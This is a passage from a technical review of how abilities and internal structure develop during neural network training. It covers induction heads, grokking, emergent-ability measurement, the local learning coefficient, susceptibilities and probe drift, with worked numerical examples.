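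In small models without MLPs, disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each and ran no such experiments on them. Something broader, such as learning to combine the work of several layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement in in-context learning. The mechanism may also change after the transition, even while the score stays steady. Barez and colleagues describe later work in which some induction heads turned into heads that represent the task as a whole.

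### A sudden change from gradual parts

The change could be so abrupt because the two heads are useful only in combination. Three weights are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose a network's output is $abc$, the target is 1, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(abc-1)^2$, and all three weights start at 0.1. The slope for $a$ is proportional to $bc$, which is only 0.01 at first, so $a$ hardly moves, and neither do $b$ and $c$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the output takes a little over 800 steps to reach 0.125 and then only about 140 more to reach 0.73. If $b$ and $c$ are instead fixed at 1, training $a$ alone raises the output from 0.1 to 0.73 in about 120 steps, with the fastest progress at the beginning.

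Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, ran the same kind of experiment on two-layer transformers. Each input showed two labeled handwritten characters and then repeated one of them, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed at random between inputs, so the model could find the answer only in the input. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time because it had learned to choose one of the two labels shown but not which one. Its accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99%.

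The researchers held some of the network's activations at ideal values from the first step of training, a method they call clamping, and let the rest of the network learn. They concluded that three parts interact to produce the jump: copying each token's information to the next position, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label to the output. The loss fell smoothly from the start when the network had to learn only to copy the label, and nearly as smoothly when it had to learn only the matching. The plateau and sudden drop returned when two of the parts had to develop together.

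The parts also help to explain when the jump happens. It came later when there were more kinds of character, which slowed the learning of the matching, or more labels, which slowed the learning of the copying.

The interaction between the three parts best explains the sharp change in this study, at least for this small artificial task. Barez and colleagues attribute the change to the combined effect of many heads that each develop gradually, but Singh and colleagues saw it even when they trained networks with only one working head in the second layer. A few gradual changes can produce a sudden jump when they are multiplied together, and a curve that adds up many such jumps can still be smooth.

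### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, described a much longer delay. They trained small networks on tables of simple operations and withheld part of each table for testing. In some cases a network learned its training examples but did no better than chance on the withheld ones for a long time, then eventually got them all right. Networks with smaller training sets needed more training to reach this point.

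Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network calculated its answers. The network, a one-layer transformer, learned addition modulo 113, in which 100 plus 20 makes 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right, but its accuracy on the rest did not approach 100% until it had gone through the training set about 10,000 times.

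The network had learned to add by rotation. It represents a number $a$ by the sine and cosine of the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number that the researchers call a frequency. If $x$ is the angle for $a$ and $y$ is the angle for $b$, it then combines them with standard identities, such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y.$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is roughly a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over a few frequencies $w_k$. Every cosine is 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

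This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would not be enough, because at frequency 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer's 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

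Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could check how much of it was already present at earlier checkpoints. They used progress measures, which are numbers that change gradually as a mechanism forms. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output scores. The excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when only those five are removed.

| Passes through the training set | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
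|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the first period the network memorised the training sums. In the second it built the rotation algorithm and came to rely on it even for sums it had memorised, so removing the five frequencies did more and more damage. The test loss dropped only after weight decay had removed most of the memorised solution, which until then had interfered with the answers to new sums. The algorithm therefore developed for thousands of passes before its effect showed in the test results.

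Weight decay or some other pressure towards small weights appears to be essential, since the networks did not grok without it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Weight decay favours the generalising circuit because it achieves the same result with smaller weights. Barez and colleagues report that this theory predicted two new effects that experiments then confirmed: a network that has grokked loses the ability when it trains further on too few examples, and a network can generalise late and only partly.

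It is unclear how far findings about grokking apply to large language models. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules in *Omnigrok*, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks, so it depends heavily on the training setup. Language models are usually trained on far more data than the networks in grokking experiments, with fewer repetitions and weaker weight decay. According to Barez and colleagues, no one has shown that the numerical results from grokking apply to large-scale pretraining.

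### Is the suddenness an artefact of the metric?

Many other reports of sudden change compare models of different sizes. In 2022, Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that are missing in smaller models and appear in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the apparent jumps often come from how researchers score the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a textbook-style account of the dispute, contrasting sharp jumps in accuracy with smooth changes in the underlying loss.

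Suppose a task requires ten tokens, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and an answer counts only if all ten are correct:

| Probability of each correct token | Average loss per token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

The loss almost halves as the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but someone looking only at the final column would think the model had learned almost nothing. The later jump in that column comes from the scoring rule.

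The objection is correct about cases like this one, but not about every case. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps could be real. It also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, while small models trained. The transition with induction heads also appears directly in the loss, which has no pass mark.

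*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the objection on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, the study measured the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This is good evidence of a threshold but not necessarily of a sudden change, because a measure can start to improve at a definite point and then improve slowly. The study's definition of an emergent ability, which *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes, requires only that models with higher pretraining loss lack the ability and models with lower loss have it.

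Differences between training runs provide stronger evidence. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition from different random starts and tested them on numbers of unfamiliar length. Their results fell into distinct clusters instead of spreading evenly between good and bad. To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused this, the researchers also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously, and the clusters remained. One bad token can still ruin a score under this measure, but there is no threshold that could create the gaps between clusters.

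### Looking for hidden breakthroughs

An average loss can hide jumps just as a strict test can create them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to look for jumps that the average conceals. It calculates the loss for each token separately and then divides every change in that loss among different directions of movement in parameter space. To a first approximation, the change in the loss on a token $x$ from one checkpoint to the next is

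$$L(x;\theta_{t+1})-L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle.$$

Each $b$ is one direction. The first bracket is the slope of the token's loss along that direction, and the second is how far the parameters moved along it. POLCA adds a correction for curvature.

Splitting the change in loss by direction in parameter space can reveal changes that even the loss on a single token hides. Suppose the slope of a token's loss is −2 along direction $b_1$ and 1 along direction $b_2$, and the parameters move 0.1 along $b_1$ and 0.2 along $b_2$. The two contributions are −0.2 and +0.2, so the loss on the token stays the same.

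The researchers chose the directions in which the loss curved most sharply at various checkpoints and dropped those that did not lower the average loss over the whole run. For each remaining direction, they added up every token's contributions over training and grouped the tokens whose curves had similar shapes.

The first test used a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves produced groups that largely matched the positions of the digits in the answer, but none that isolated the skill of carrying a 1 to the next column. In the group with the most carries, only 51% of the tokens involved one, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. An older method, which divides the loss change among individual parameters instead of directions, reached 79%.

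The average loss had levelled off by about step 1,000, but 36% of the POLCA groups had their breakthrough after that, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. The researchers then used POLCA on a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where the groups often corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the opening clause of a sentence.

These results support the idea that a flat or smooth curve can hide separate learning events, but they do not show how sudden the events are. POLCA dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The 97% figure comes from the best group, and POLCA forms new groups for every direction, which gives it more chances to find a nearly pure one. Also, a jump along one direction may not change the model's answers if movement along another cancels it.

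The method would be hard to use on a large model. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured each token's loss every 20 steps in the addition experiment, but the public checkpoints of large models are often thousands of steps apart.

### How well does the timing repeat?

A transition seen in one run could be an accident of that run's starting weights or data order. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tested how much these matter by training nine more versions of each of five Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. With the originals, this gave ten runs per size.

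Models of every size began to do better than chance on the easier benchmarks at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. This is close to the start of the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. Information about grammar and meaning also became easier to extract from the activations at about that step, and most of these measures had levelled off by step 10,000.

The researchers also used statistics of the weights alone, such as norms and variances, to divide each run into five stages. For the 160-million-parameter model, the boundaries fell at around steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with a standard deviation of at most 1,600 steps across the ten runs. The largest model varied much more between runs. Its first boundary fell at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps, even after the two most unusual runs were excluded.

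Some of the regularity may come from the training schedule, which was the same in all the runs. The representations changed fastest at around step 2,000, when the learning rate reached its peak. Varying the schedule as well as the random seed would show how much of the timing depends on the schedule. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so smaller differences in timing cannot be detected there.

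Training runs that develop on the same timetable can still produce models that give different answers. On individual multiple-choice questions, the finished models of a given size agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was higher at step 1,000, at about 0.7. Van der Wal and colleagues think this was because the models all started out with the same wrong default answers.

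### Can progress measures predict anything?

Researchers could not have used the restricted and excluded losses as a warning during the original grokking run, because they learned which five frequencies mattered only by studying the finished network. POLCA likewise takes its directions from checkpoints from a completed run. The same problem affects developmental stages that researchers identify with the local learning coefficient. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for early warning from a model's internals is retrospective.

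Understanding the mechanism behind a behaviour does not let researchers predict when the behaviour will change. In the grokking experiment, the restricted loss was falling long before the test loss dropped, but Nanda and colleagues had no rule for how far it had to fall before that drop would occur. They say they still cannot predict when such a transition will happen.

A progress measure designed for one run may also fail on the next. Earlier work reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that different training settings can lead networks to learn different mechanisms for the same addition task. A small change to the task can also make a measure fail. When researchers applied the frequency analysis for addition to networks that had learned modular multiplication, nearly every frequency seemed to matter, as if there were no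 simple algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that these networks turn multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. A frequency analysis suited to exponents reveals a simple pattern, which someone monitoring the network with the measures for addition would have missed.

Induction heads are easier to monitor because the same test works on any new transformer. Developers can give the model repeated random tokens during training and see whether the heads have formed. The test requires researchers to know what to look for, so it cannot reveal an unfamiliar mechanism.

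Other mechanisms have also appeared before the abilities they support. Barez and colleagues describe fact-recall circuits that formed while performance on factual questions was still flat, and attention patterns for syntax that formed before a model improved on a grammar test. Suppressing the syntax patterns delayed the grammatical ability, so the order was probably not a coincidence. But in these studies, too, researchers identified the early structure after the abilities had appeared.

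Researchers can use more general measures without knowing a mechanism in advance, but so far they learn less from them about particular abilities. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) use two numbers that can be calculated for any transformer. One measures how distinct a document's activations are from those of other documents, and the other measures how many directions the activations vary in. They use these numbers to interpret the training of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as a phase transition. Researchers can distinguish trained from untrained networks with these measures, but can't predict which ability will appear next.

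Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict a run's final performance before training finished. In the two unusual 410-million-parameter runs, the weights departed from the normal sequence of stages long before benchmark scores fell. Even so, the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably.

The most successful forecast that Barez and colleagues describe uses models' performance rather than internal measurements, so it doesn't require identifying the mechanism behind an ability. Researchers fine-tune small models on a task with varying amounts of data, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They use the size of this shift to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation will have the ability without fine-tuning.

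## Can the geometry of the loss show when a network's structure changes?

Researchers at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, and the University of Melbourne have been developing a measure that depends only on how the loss changes when the parameters move slightly away from a checkpoint. Unlike the progress measures for grokking, it does not require researchers to know the mechanism in advance.

### Flat directions in the loss landscape

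Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape in which each setting of the parameters is a location, the loss is the height, and training moves downhill. Nobody can draw this landscape for a model with billions of parameters, but researchers can learn about its shape near a checkpoint by changing the parameters slightly and measuring the loss.

The parameters can change in some directions without affecting the loss, so the loss surface is flat in those directions. Rescaling a neuron in network A, the earlier example with four weights, moves the parameters in such a direction. The network's output depends only on the product $a_1w_1$ for positive inputs and only on $a_2w_2$ for negative ones. Training data with both positive and negative inputs therefore constrain these two products and leave two flat directions, while positive inputs alone would leave three.

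When a network begins to use a new mechanism, weights that could previously vary without changing the loss should start to affect it. Some weights should become free to vary again when the network simplifies a mechanism. Researchers hope to detect such changes from the shape of the loss landscape and then work out what they were.

### The local learning coefficient

The measure comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. Classical statistics usually assumes that different parameter values give different functions, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best fit. Neural networks break both assumptions, and statisticians call such models singular.

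*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) adapted Watanabe's central quantity to a single solution. Take all the parameter settings near a minimum $\theta^*$ whose loss is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the loss at $\theta^*$, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume they fill. As the tolerance shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

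The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The constants $c$ and $m$ matter much less when the tolerance is small.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and its loss is $w^2$. The loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum when $w$ is between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. Lowering the tolerance $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from about 0.63 to 0.2, because $w^4$ is flatter near its minimum. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC.

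Multiplying the loss by a constant makes it steeper but does not change the LLC. If the loss is $100w^2$ instead of $w^2$, the interval is ten times shorter at every tolerance, but it shrinks at the same rate, so the LLC is still 1/2. The LLC is therefore roughly a count of the directions that the data constrain, where each direction adds one half, or less if the loss grows like $w^4$ along it.

Network A has an LLC of 1 when the data include both positive and negative inputs, and 1/2 when they include only positive ones. Network B computes the same function with very different weights and has the same LLC as A. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that any smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves the LLC the same, but it can change the norm of the weights. Exact LLC values are hard to calculate even for simple designs. *Upper Bounds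 for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formula for an upper bound on the LLC in three-layer networks.

The theory also suggests why training might proceed in stages. It concerns Bayesian learning, in which the learner considers every parameter setting at once and weights each one by how well it fits the data. With $n$ examples, such a learner favours the region of parameters with the lowest value of

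$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda\log n,$$

where $L$ is the region's minimum loss. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. The learner favours the first region until it has seen about 20,000 examples, then quickly switches to the second. Real networks learn by gradient steps, so the theory does not guarantee that they make similar switches.

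### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume directly in millions of dimensions. The usual estimator takes random samples of the parameters near the checkpoint and scales up the average rise in loss:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss of the samples} - L(\theta^*)\big).$$

To get the samples, the software starts at the checkpoint and repeats a noisy version of a training step:

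$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L(\theta) + \gamma(\theta-\theta^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi.$$

The first term in the brackets moves the parameters towards lower loss, the second moves them back towards the checkpoint, and $\xi$ is random noise. Where the loss is flat, the noise can move the parameters far without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. With a loss of $w^2$ and without the second term, the average loss of the samples is $1/(2n\beta)$, which gives the correct estimate of 1/2. With a loss of $w^4$, the average is $1/(4n\beta)$, which gives 1/4.

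Researchers have to choose several settings:

- The step size $\eta$ determines how fast the samples spread out. If it is too small, they do not get far enough in the available steps, and if it is too large, the loss can grow without limit.
- The inverse temperature $n\beta$ determines how strongly the loss holds the samples near the bottom of the valley. Larger values are closer to the theoretical definition, but they need smaller steps and longer runs.
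- The localization strength $\gamma$ determines the pull towards the checkpoint. With a weak pull, the samples may escape to a different solution. With a very strong one, they hardly move, and the estimate reflects $\gamma$ more than it reflects the loss.
- The number and length of the sampling runs, known as chains, determine how noisy the estimate is. Researchers often discard the early steps of each chain.

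The settings vary between papers. *The Local Learning Coefficient* reports experiments with $\gamma = 1$, while *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses $\gamma = 0.01$ and discards the first 2,500 of the 4,000 steps in each chain. The second paper chose its settings by testing many combinations, and some of the chains diverged.

The pull towards the checkpoint also makes the estimate depend on steepness, which the exact LLC ignores. For a loss of $\frac{1}{2}\mu w^2$, where $\mu$ is the curvature, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, calculate that the estimate is

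$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}$$

instead of 1/2. With $n\beta = 21.7$ and $\gamma = 100$, a direction needs a curvature of about 4.6 to count for even half as much as it should.

The sampler seems to work where researchers can check it. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that its estimates agreed with those of a slower standard method, though they are not guaranteed to be unbiased. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared samplers on networks with up to roughly 100 million parameters and no nonlinear functions, for which the exact LLC is known, and found that samplers that adapt the step size for each parameter did best. The exact LLC is unknown for transformers, so researchers can't check estimates for them against it.

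Checkpoints from the middle of training cause another problem, because they are not at a minimum. The sampler may find parameters with a lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative, although a true LLC is never negative.

### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs. At each checkpoint they ran 20 chains of 200 steps, using the values of $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the last calculation. They divided training into stages at the plateaus in the LLC curve, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure that coincided with each stage.

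| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | The model learns which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | It begins to use word order and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
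| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The changes in the LLC add up to about 58. If the data constrained all 3 million parameters, the LLC would be about 1.5 million. Some of this gap must reflect real redundancy, but the estimator also misses many gently curved directions. It is therefore safer to look at how the estimate changes than to treat it as a count of constrained parameters.

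The first two stages are weak evidence for the method because the loss also changed most then, so the loss curve alone would have shown that the model was learning a lot. LM3 is more interesting, since the LLC fell while the model was still improving. Hoogland and colleagues think interaction between heads may have caused this, but they didn't establish how.

Their second model provides better evidence that the LLC can show changes that are not apparent from the loss. It was a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. Its LLC rose by about 170 in the first 40,000 steps. Over the next 280,000 steps, the LLC fell by about 56, while the loss fell by only 0.12. During this later period, many weights in the last normalization layer went to zero, and the model became less accurate on unusually large inputs. Statistics based on curvature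 did not show the same clear stages.

Similar stages appeared when the researchers trained the models from other random starting points. But the match between stages and structure is only a correlation, and they call it "suggestive evidence". They also chose their interpretations after finding the stages. Networks change in so many ways during training that researchers who searched through enough measurements would probably find a change to match almost any period.

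### Measuring single attention heads

An LLC for the whole model cannot show which part of it changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC for one attention head at a time in the same kind of two-layer model, keeping all the other weights fixed. They could also calculate the loss on different texts, such as code, to see how much a head mattered for them.

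The researchers automatically grouped the heads by the shape of their curves over training, and the groups matched the types they had identified from the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as matching brackets, had low values, while heads that had memorised many multigrams (common sequences of tokens, with or without gaps) had high values. Two induction heads had almost the same value on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. The researchers disabled each head in turn and found that the one with the higher value on code mattered more for predictions involving punctuation and special characters.

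The measurements also led the researchers to a circuit they had not known about. They estimated each head's LLC on data generated by a one-layer model, which can only produce fairly simple patterns. These values began to fall in the third stage of training for the first-layer heads that had memorised multigrams. The researchers suspected that these heads were losing some simple multigrams as they came to support second-layer heads in handling more complicated ones.

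To test this, they took a single second-layer head that specialised in matching brackets and replaced the first-layer heads' contribution to it with the average value of that contribution. This made the model worse at closing nested brackets, and the effect appeared at about the point in training when they expected the heads' role to change. By the end of training, the model hardly relied on the connection to close simple brackets. They named the combination of heads the multigram circuit.

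This is better evidence than the match between stages and abilities, because the researchers used the geometry to form a hypothesis and then tested it by intervening in the network. But Wang and colleagues do not claim that their estimated values are accurate. They think the estimates rank the heads correctly, but they have no exact values to check them against.

### Susceptibilities

Researchers can use the same samples to ask how a component would respond to different training data. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced a measure of this called susceptibility, borrowing the term from physics, where it describes how a material responds to an external influence such as a magnetic field. For a component $C$ and an example $x$ it is

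$$\chi_x^C = -\text{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\; \ell_x - L\big),$$

where $\phi_C$ is the rise in loss from changing only that component's weights, $\ell_x$ is the loss on the example and $L$ is the average loss. The covariance is positive if the two quantities tend to be high in the same samples. The susceptibility is then negative, which means that giving the example slightly more weight in the training data should lower $\phi_C$. Researchers can estimate this without retraining the network.

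*Structural Inference* used susceptibilities to separate known groups of attention heads in a 3-million-parameter model. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) then measured susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M, the smallest model they studied. They hoped to infer a model's structure from its responses to examples, much as physicists infer what a material is made of from how it responds to light.

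Tokens with similar susceptibilities formed 510 clusters. Most of the clusters the researchers checked had a clear theme. Asterisks used for multiplication and those used for formatting were in different clusters, while different variable names that followed a multiplication sign were in the same cluster. About half of the clusters matched a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in a larger Pythia model, so two quite different methods recovered some of the same structure.

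The clusters also held together when the researchers measured them in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But they found only 241 to 358 clusters when they searched the larger models for new ones. Larger models surely respond to more patterns than a 14-million-parameter one, so the method probably missed many of them. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling may become harder with more parameters, or that the responses to more patterns may blur the clusters together.

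### Using geometry to choose training data

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data affects a network, researchers can also work backwards from the change they want. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this approach patterning. If $\chi$ is a table of susceptibilities and $d\mu$ is the desired change in the measurements, the smallest change in the data that should produce it is

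$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu,$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is a generalised inverse of the table.

In one experiment, researchers retrained a 3-million-parameter language model and changed how much the tokens that susceptibilities linked to induction heads counted in training. Ignoring these tokens almost entirely prevented the heads from forming, while counting them four times made the heads form earlier. The susceptibilities had therefore identified relevant data, although anyone who knew that induction heads copy repeated text could have guessed which tokens to choose.

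A second experiment tested the LLC more directly. Researchers trained small transformers to classify sequences of brackets, using data that two different rules fitted perfectly. One rule checks that the brackets are correctly nested, and the other only checks that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Theory suggests that training should favour the rule with the lower LLC. The researchers added sequences that would be correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, because these seemed likely to raise the LLC of the nesting rule. They did, and all 100 models trained on the new data learned the counting rule.

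The researchers also designed data to have the opposite effect by raising the LLC of the counting solution. The models shifted towards nesting, with average accuracy on the test that separates the rules rising from 0.31 to 0.50. But the LLC of both solutions fell. It fell further for the nesting solution, so the relative change was in the intended direction, but not for the reason the researchers had predicted. They think the change in the data may have been too large for their method, which assumes very small changes.

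Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, have since applied patterning to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, and they often favour long or heavily formatted ones. Reweighting the training examples raised accuracy by 14.2 points on test questions where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but lowered it by 14 points where the better answer had the more elaborate style, leaving the overall score about the same. The same example weights also reduced the bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters.

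This result is useful for correcting a known bias, but it gives little evidence about whether researchers can detect new structure. The experimenters defined the desired change by the model's losses on the benchmark and didn't need to identify the mechanism behind the bias. The largest model on which they did the sampling has 9 billion parameters, and the largest K2-Horizon model is about 40 times that size. They only retrained the 27-billion-parameter model, using weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter one.

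### Does the LLC track a known circuit?

Supporters of the geometric approach can point to a growing number of studies. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) cites these studies as evidence that Bayesian ideas are useful for studying networks trained by ordinary gradient steps. Barez and colleagues note that the LLC can distinguish models trained in different ways even when their training losses are similar. The main practical attraction of the geometric approach is that researchers can apply the same measurement to every component at every checkpoint, without a separate theory of each mechanism.

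Estimating the LLC takes considerable compute. Hoogland and colleagues' main LLC curve for their 3-million-parameter language model took about 200 GPU hours, although using fewer chains reduced this to about 2 TPU hours for later runs. Their original settings require 4,000 sampling steps per checkpoint. Applying them to the 68 public checkpoints of K2-Horizon's largest model would take 272,000 steps, more than half the number used to train the model, though the batches could be much smaller.

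A more serious objection was that nobody had checked the measurements in a large language model against a circuit found by other means. Ji and colleagues did this in November 2026 with all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B. They studied how the model closes nested brackets and used interventions to identify a circuit of 26 of its 144 attention heads and MLPs. They identified this circuit before they compared it with the geometry.

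The standard sampler failed. With commonly used settings, including $\gamma = 100$, it typically moved the weights by about three times their usual size, and every chain left the region where the model's predictions were nearly unchanged. The estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 cases. For the finished model, the loss on closing brackets fell from 1.38 to 0.81 during sampling, because the sampler was in effect training the model further on the test examples. Keeping the chains close enough would have required a $\gamma$ of about 700,000, and the loss would then have had almost no influence on where they went.

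It is unclear how much this problem affects the earlier results. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates in their small models. But they used $\gamma = 100$ for the language model, which lets a weight that the loss doesn't constrain move by about 0.1. That may be larger than many of the weights.

Ji and colleagues therefore used only changes small enough to preserve the model's predictions. Within that range, the loss rose almost exactly as curvature alone would predict. In the setting they checked most closely, effects other than curvature typically made up about 0.03% of the estimate. This weakens one of the main arguments for the LLC, that it detects kinds of flatness that curvature misses. Pythia-1B may have such flatness, but it barely affected what they could measure.

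They then tested whether the geometry changed when components became more important. For each component, they compared the change in total curvature between neighbouring checkpoints with the change in the effect of disabling it. The typical correlation was 0.51. It was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own effect with the median effect across all components, so most of the agreement came from a trend that the whole model shared.

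A count of the constrained directions, which is closer to the definition of the LLC, was more specific to each component. Its correlation with the effect of disabling a component was 0.47 for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those in it. The difference between $w^2$ and $100w^2$ explains how this can happen. Once a circuit has formed, it can become more important by affecting the output more strongly along directions that the data already constrain, without changing the count.

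A simpler measurement, how much the predictions change when a component's output becomes slightly larger or smaller, followed the components' importance far better. Its correlation with the effect of disabling the component was 0.97, which is unsurprising because disabling a component amounts to reducing its output to zero. Still, researchers who want to know when a known component becomes important can use this measurement more easily than the LLC.

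Ji and colleagues still see a close relationship between geometry and mechanism, as long as researchers choose the right measurement and keep the changes small. They tested only one model on one artificial task, and the results may not carry over to ordinary text. On the finished model, the LLC estimates ranked components in much the same order as tests that disabled them, with a correlation of 0.64 for artificial bracket sequences, but the correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

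## Can a learned feature be followed from one checkpoint to the next?

Measures such as the LLC may show that part of a network has changed, but not what that part now represents. To find out when a model began to represent plural nouns, for example, researchers have to recognise the same feature at different checkpoints. This is hard because the direction that represents a feature keeps changing as the network trains.

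### Why probes go out of date

Suppose a layer has only two activations. At one checkpoint the first activation is high for plural nouns, and at a later checkpoint the second one is. The layers that follow have adapted, so the model still distinguishes plural nouns from singular ones. Researchers often test for such information with a probe, a simple classifier fitted to a model's activations. A probe fitted at the first checkpoint would rely on the first activation and fail at the later checkpoint, as if the model had lost the distinction.

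Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probe accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The activations still contained the information, though. Probes worked normally again in all nine cases after Dingeto fitted a linear map (plus a constant shift) between the old and new activations for the same inputs. A rotation alone undid only about half of the drift, so the activations had also stretched or shrunk in some directions.

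Other probes last much longer. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe fitted at step 400,000 to predict how well a model would do on a task still scored 0.74 at step 2,627,000, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes fitted to a pretrained model generally still worked on the tokens of a text after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. So researchers have to recheck an old probe before trusting it, and if it fails, they can't conclude that the model has lost the information.

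### From sparse autoencoders to crosscoders

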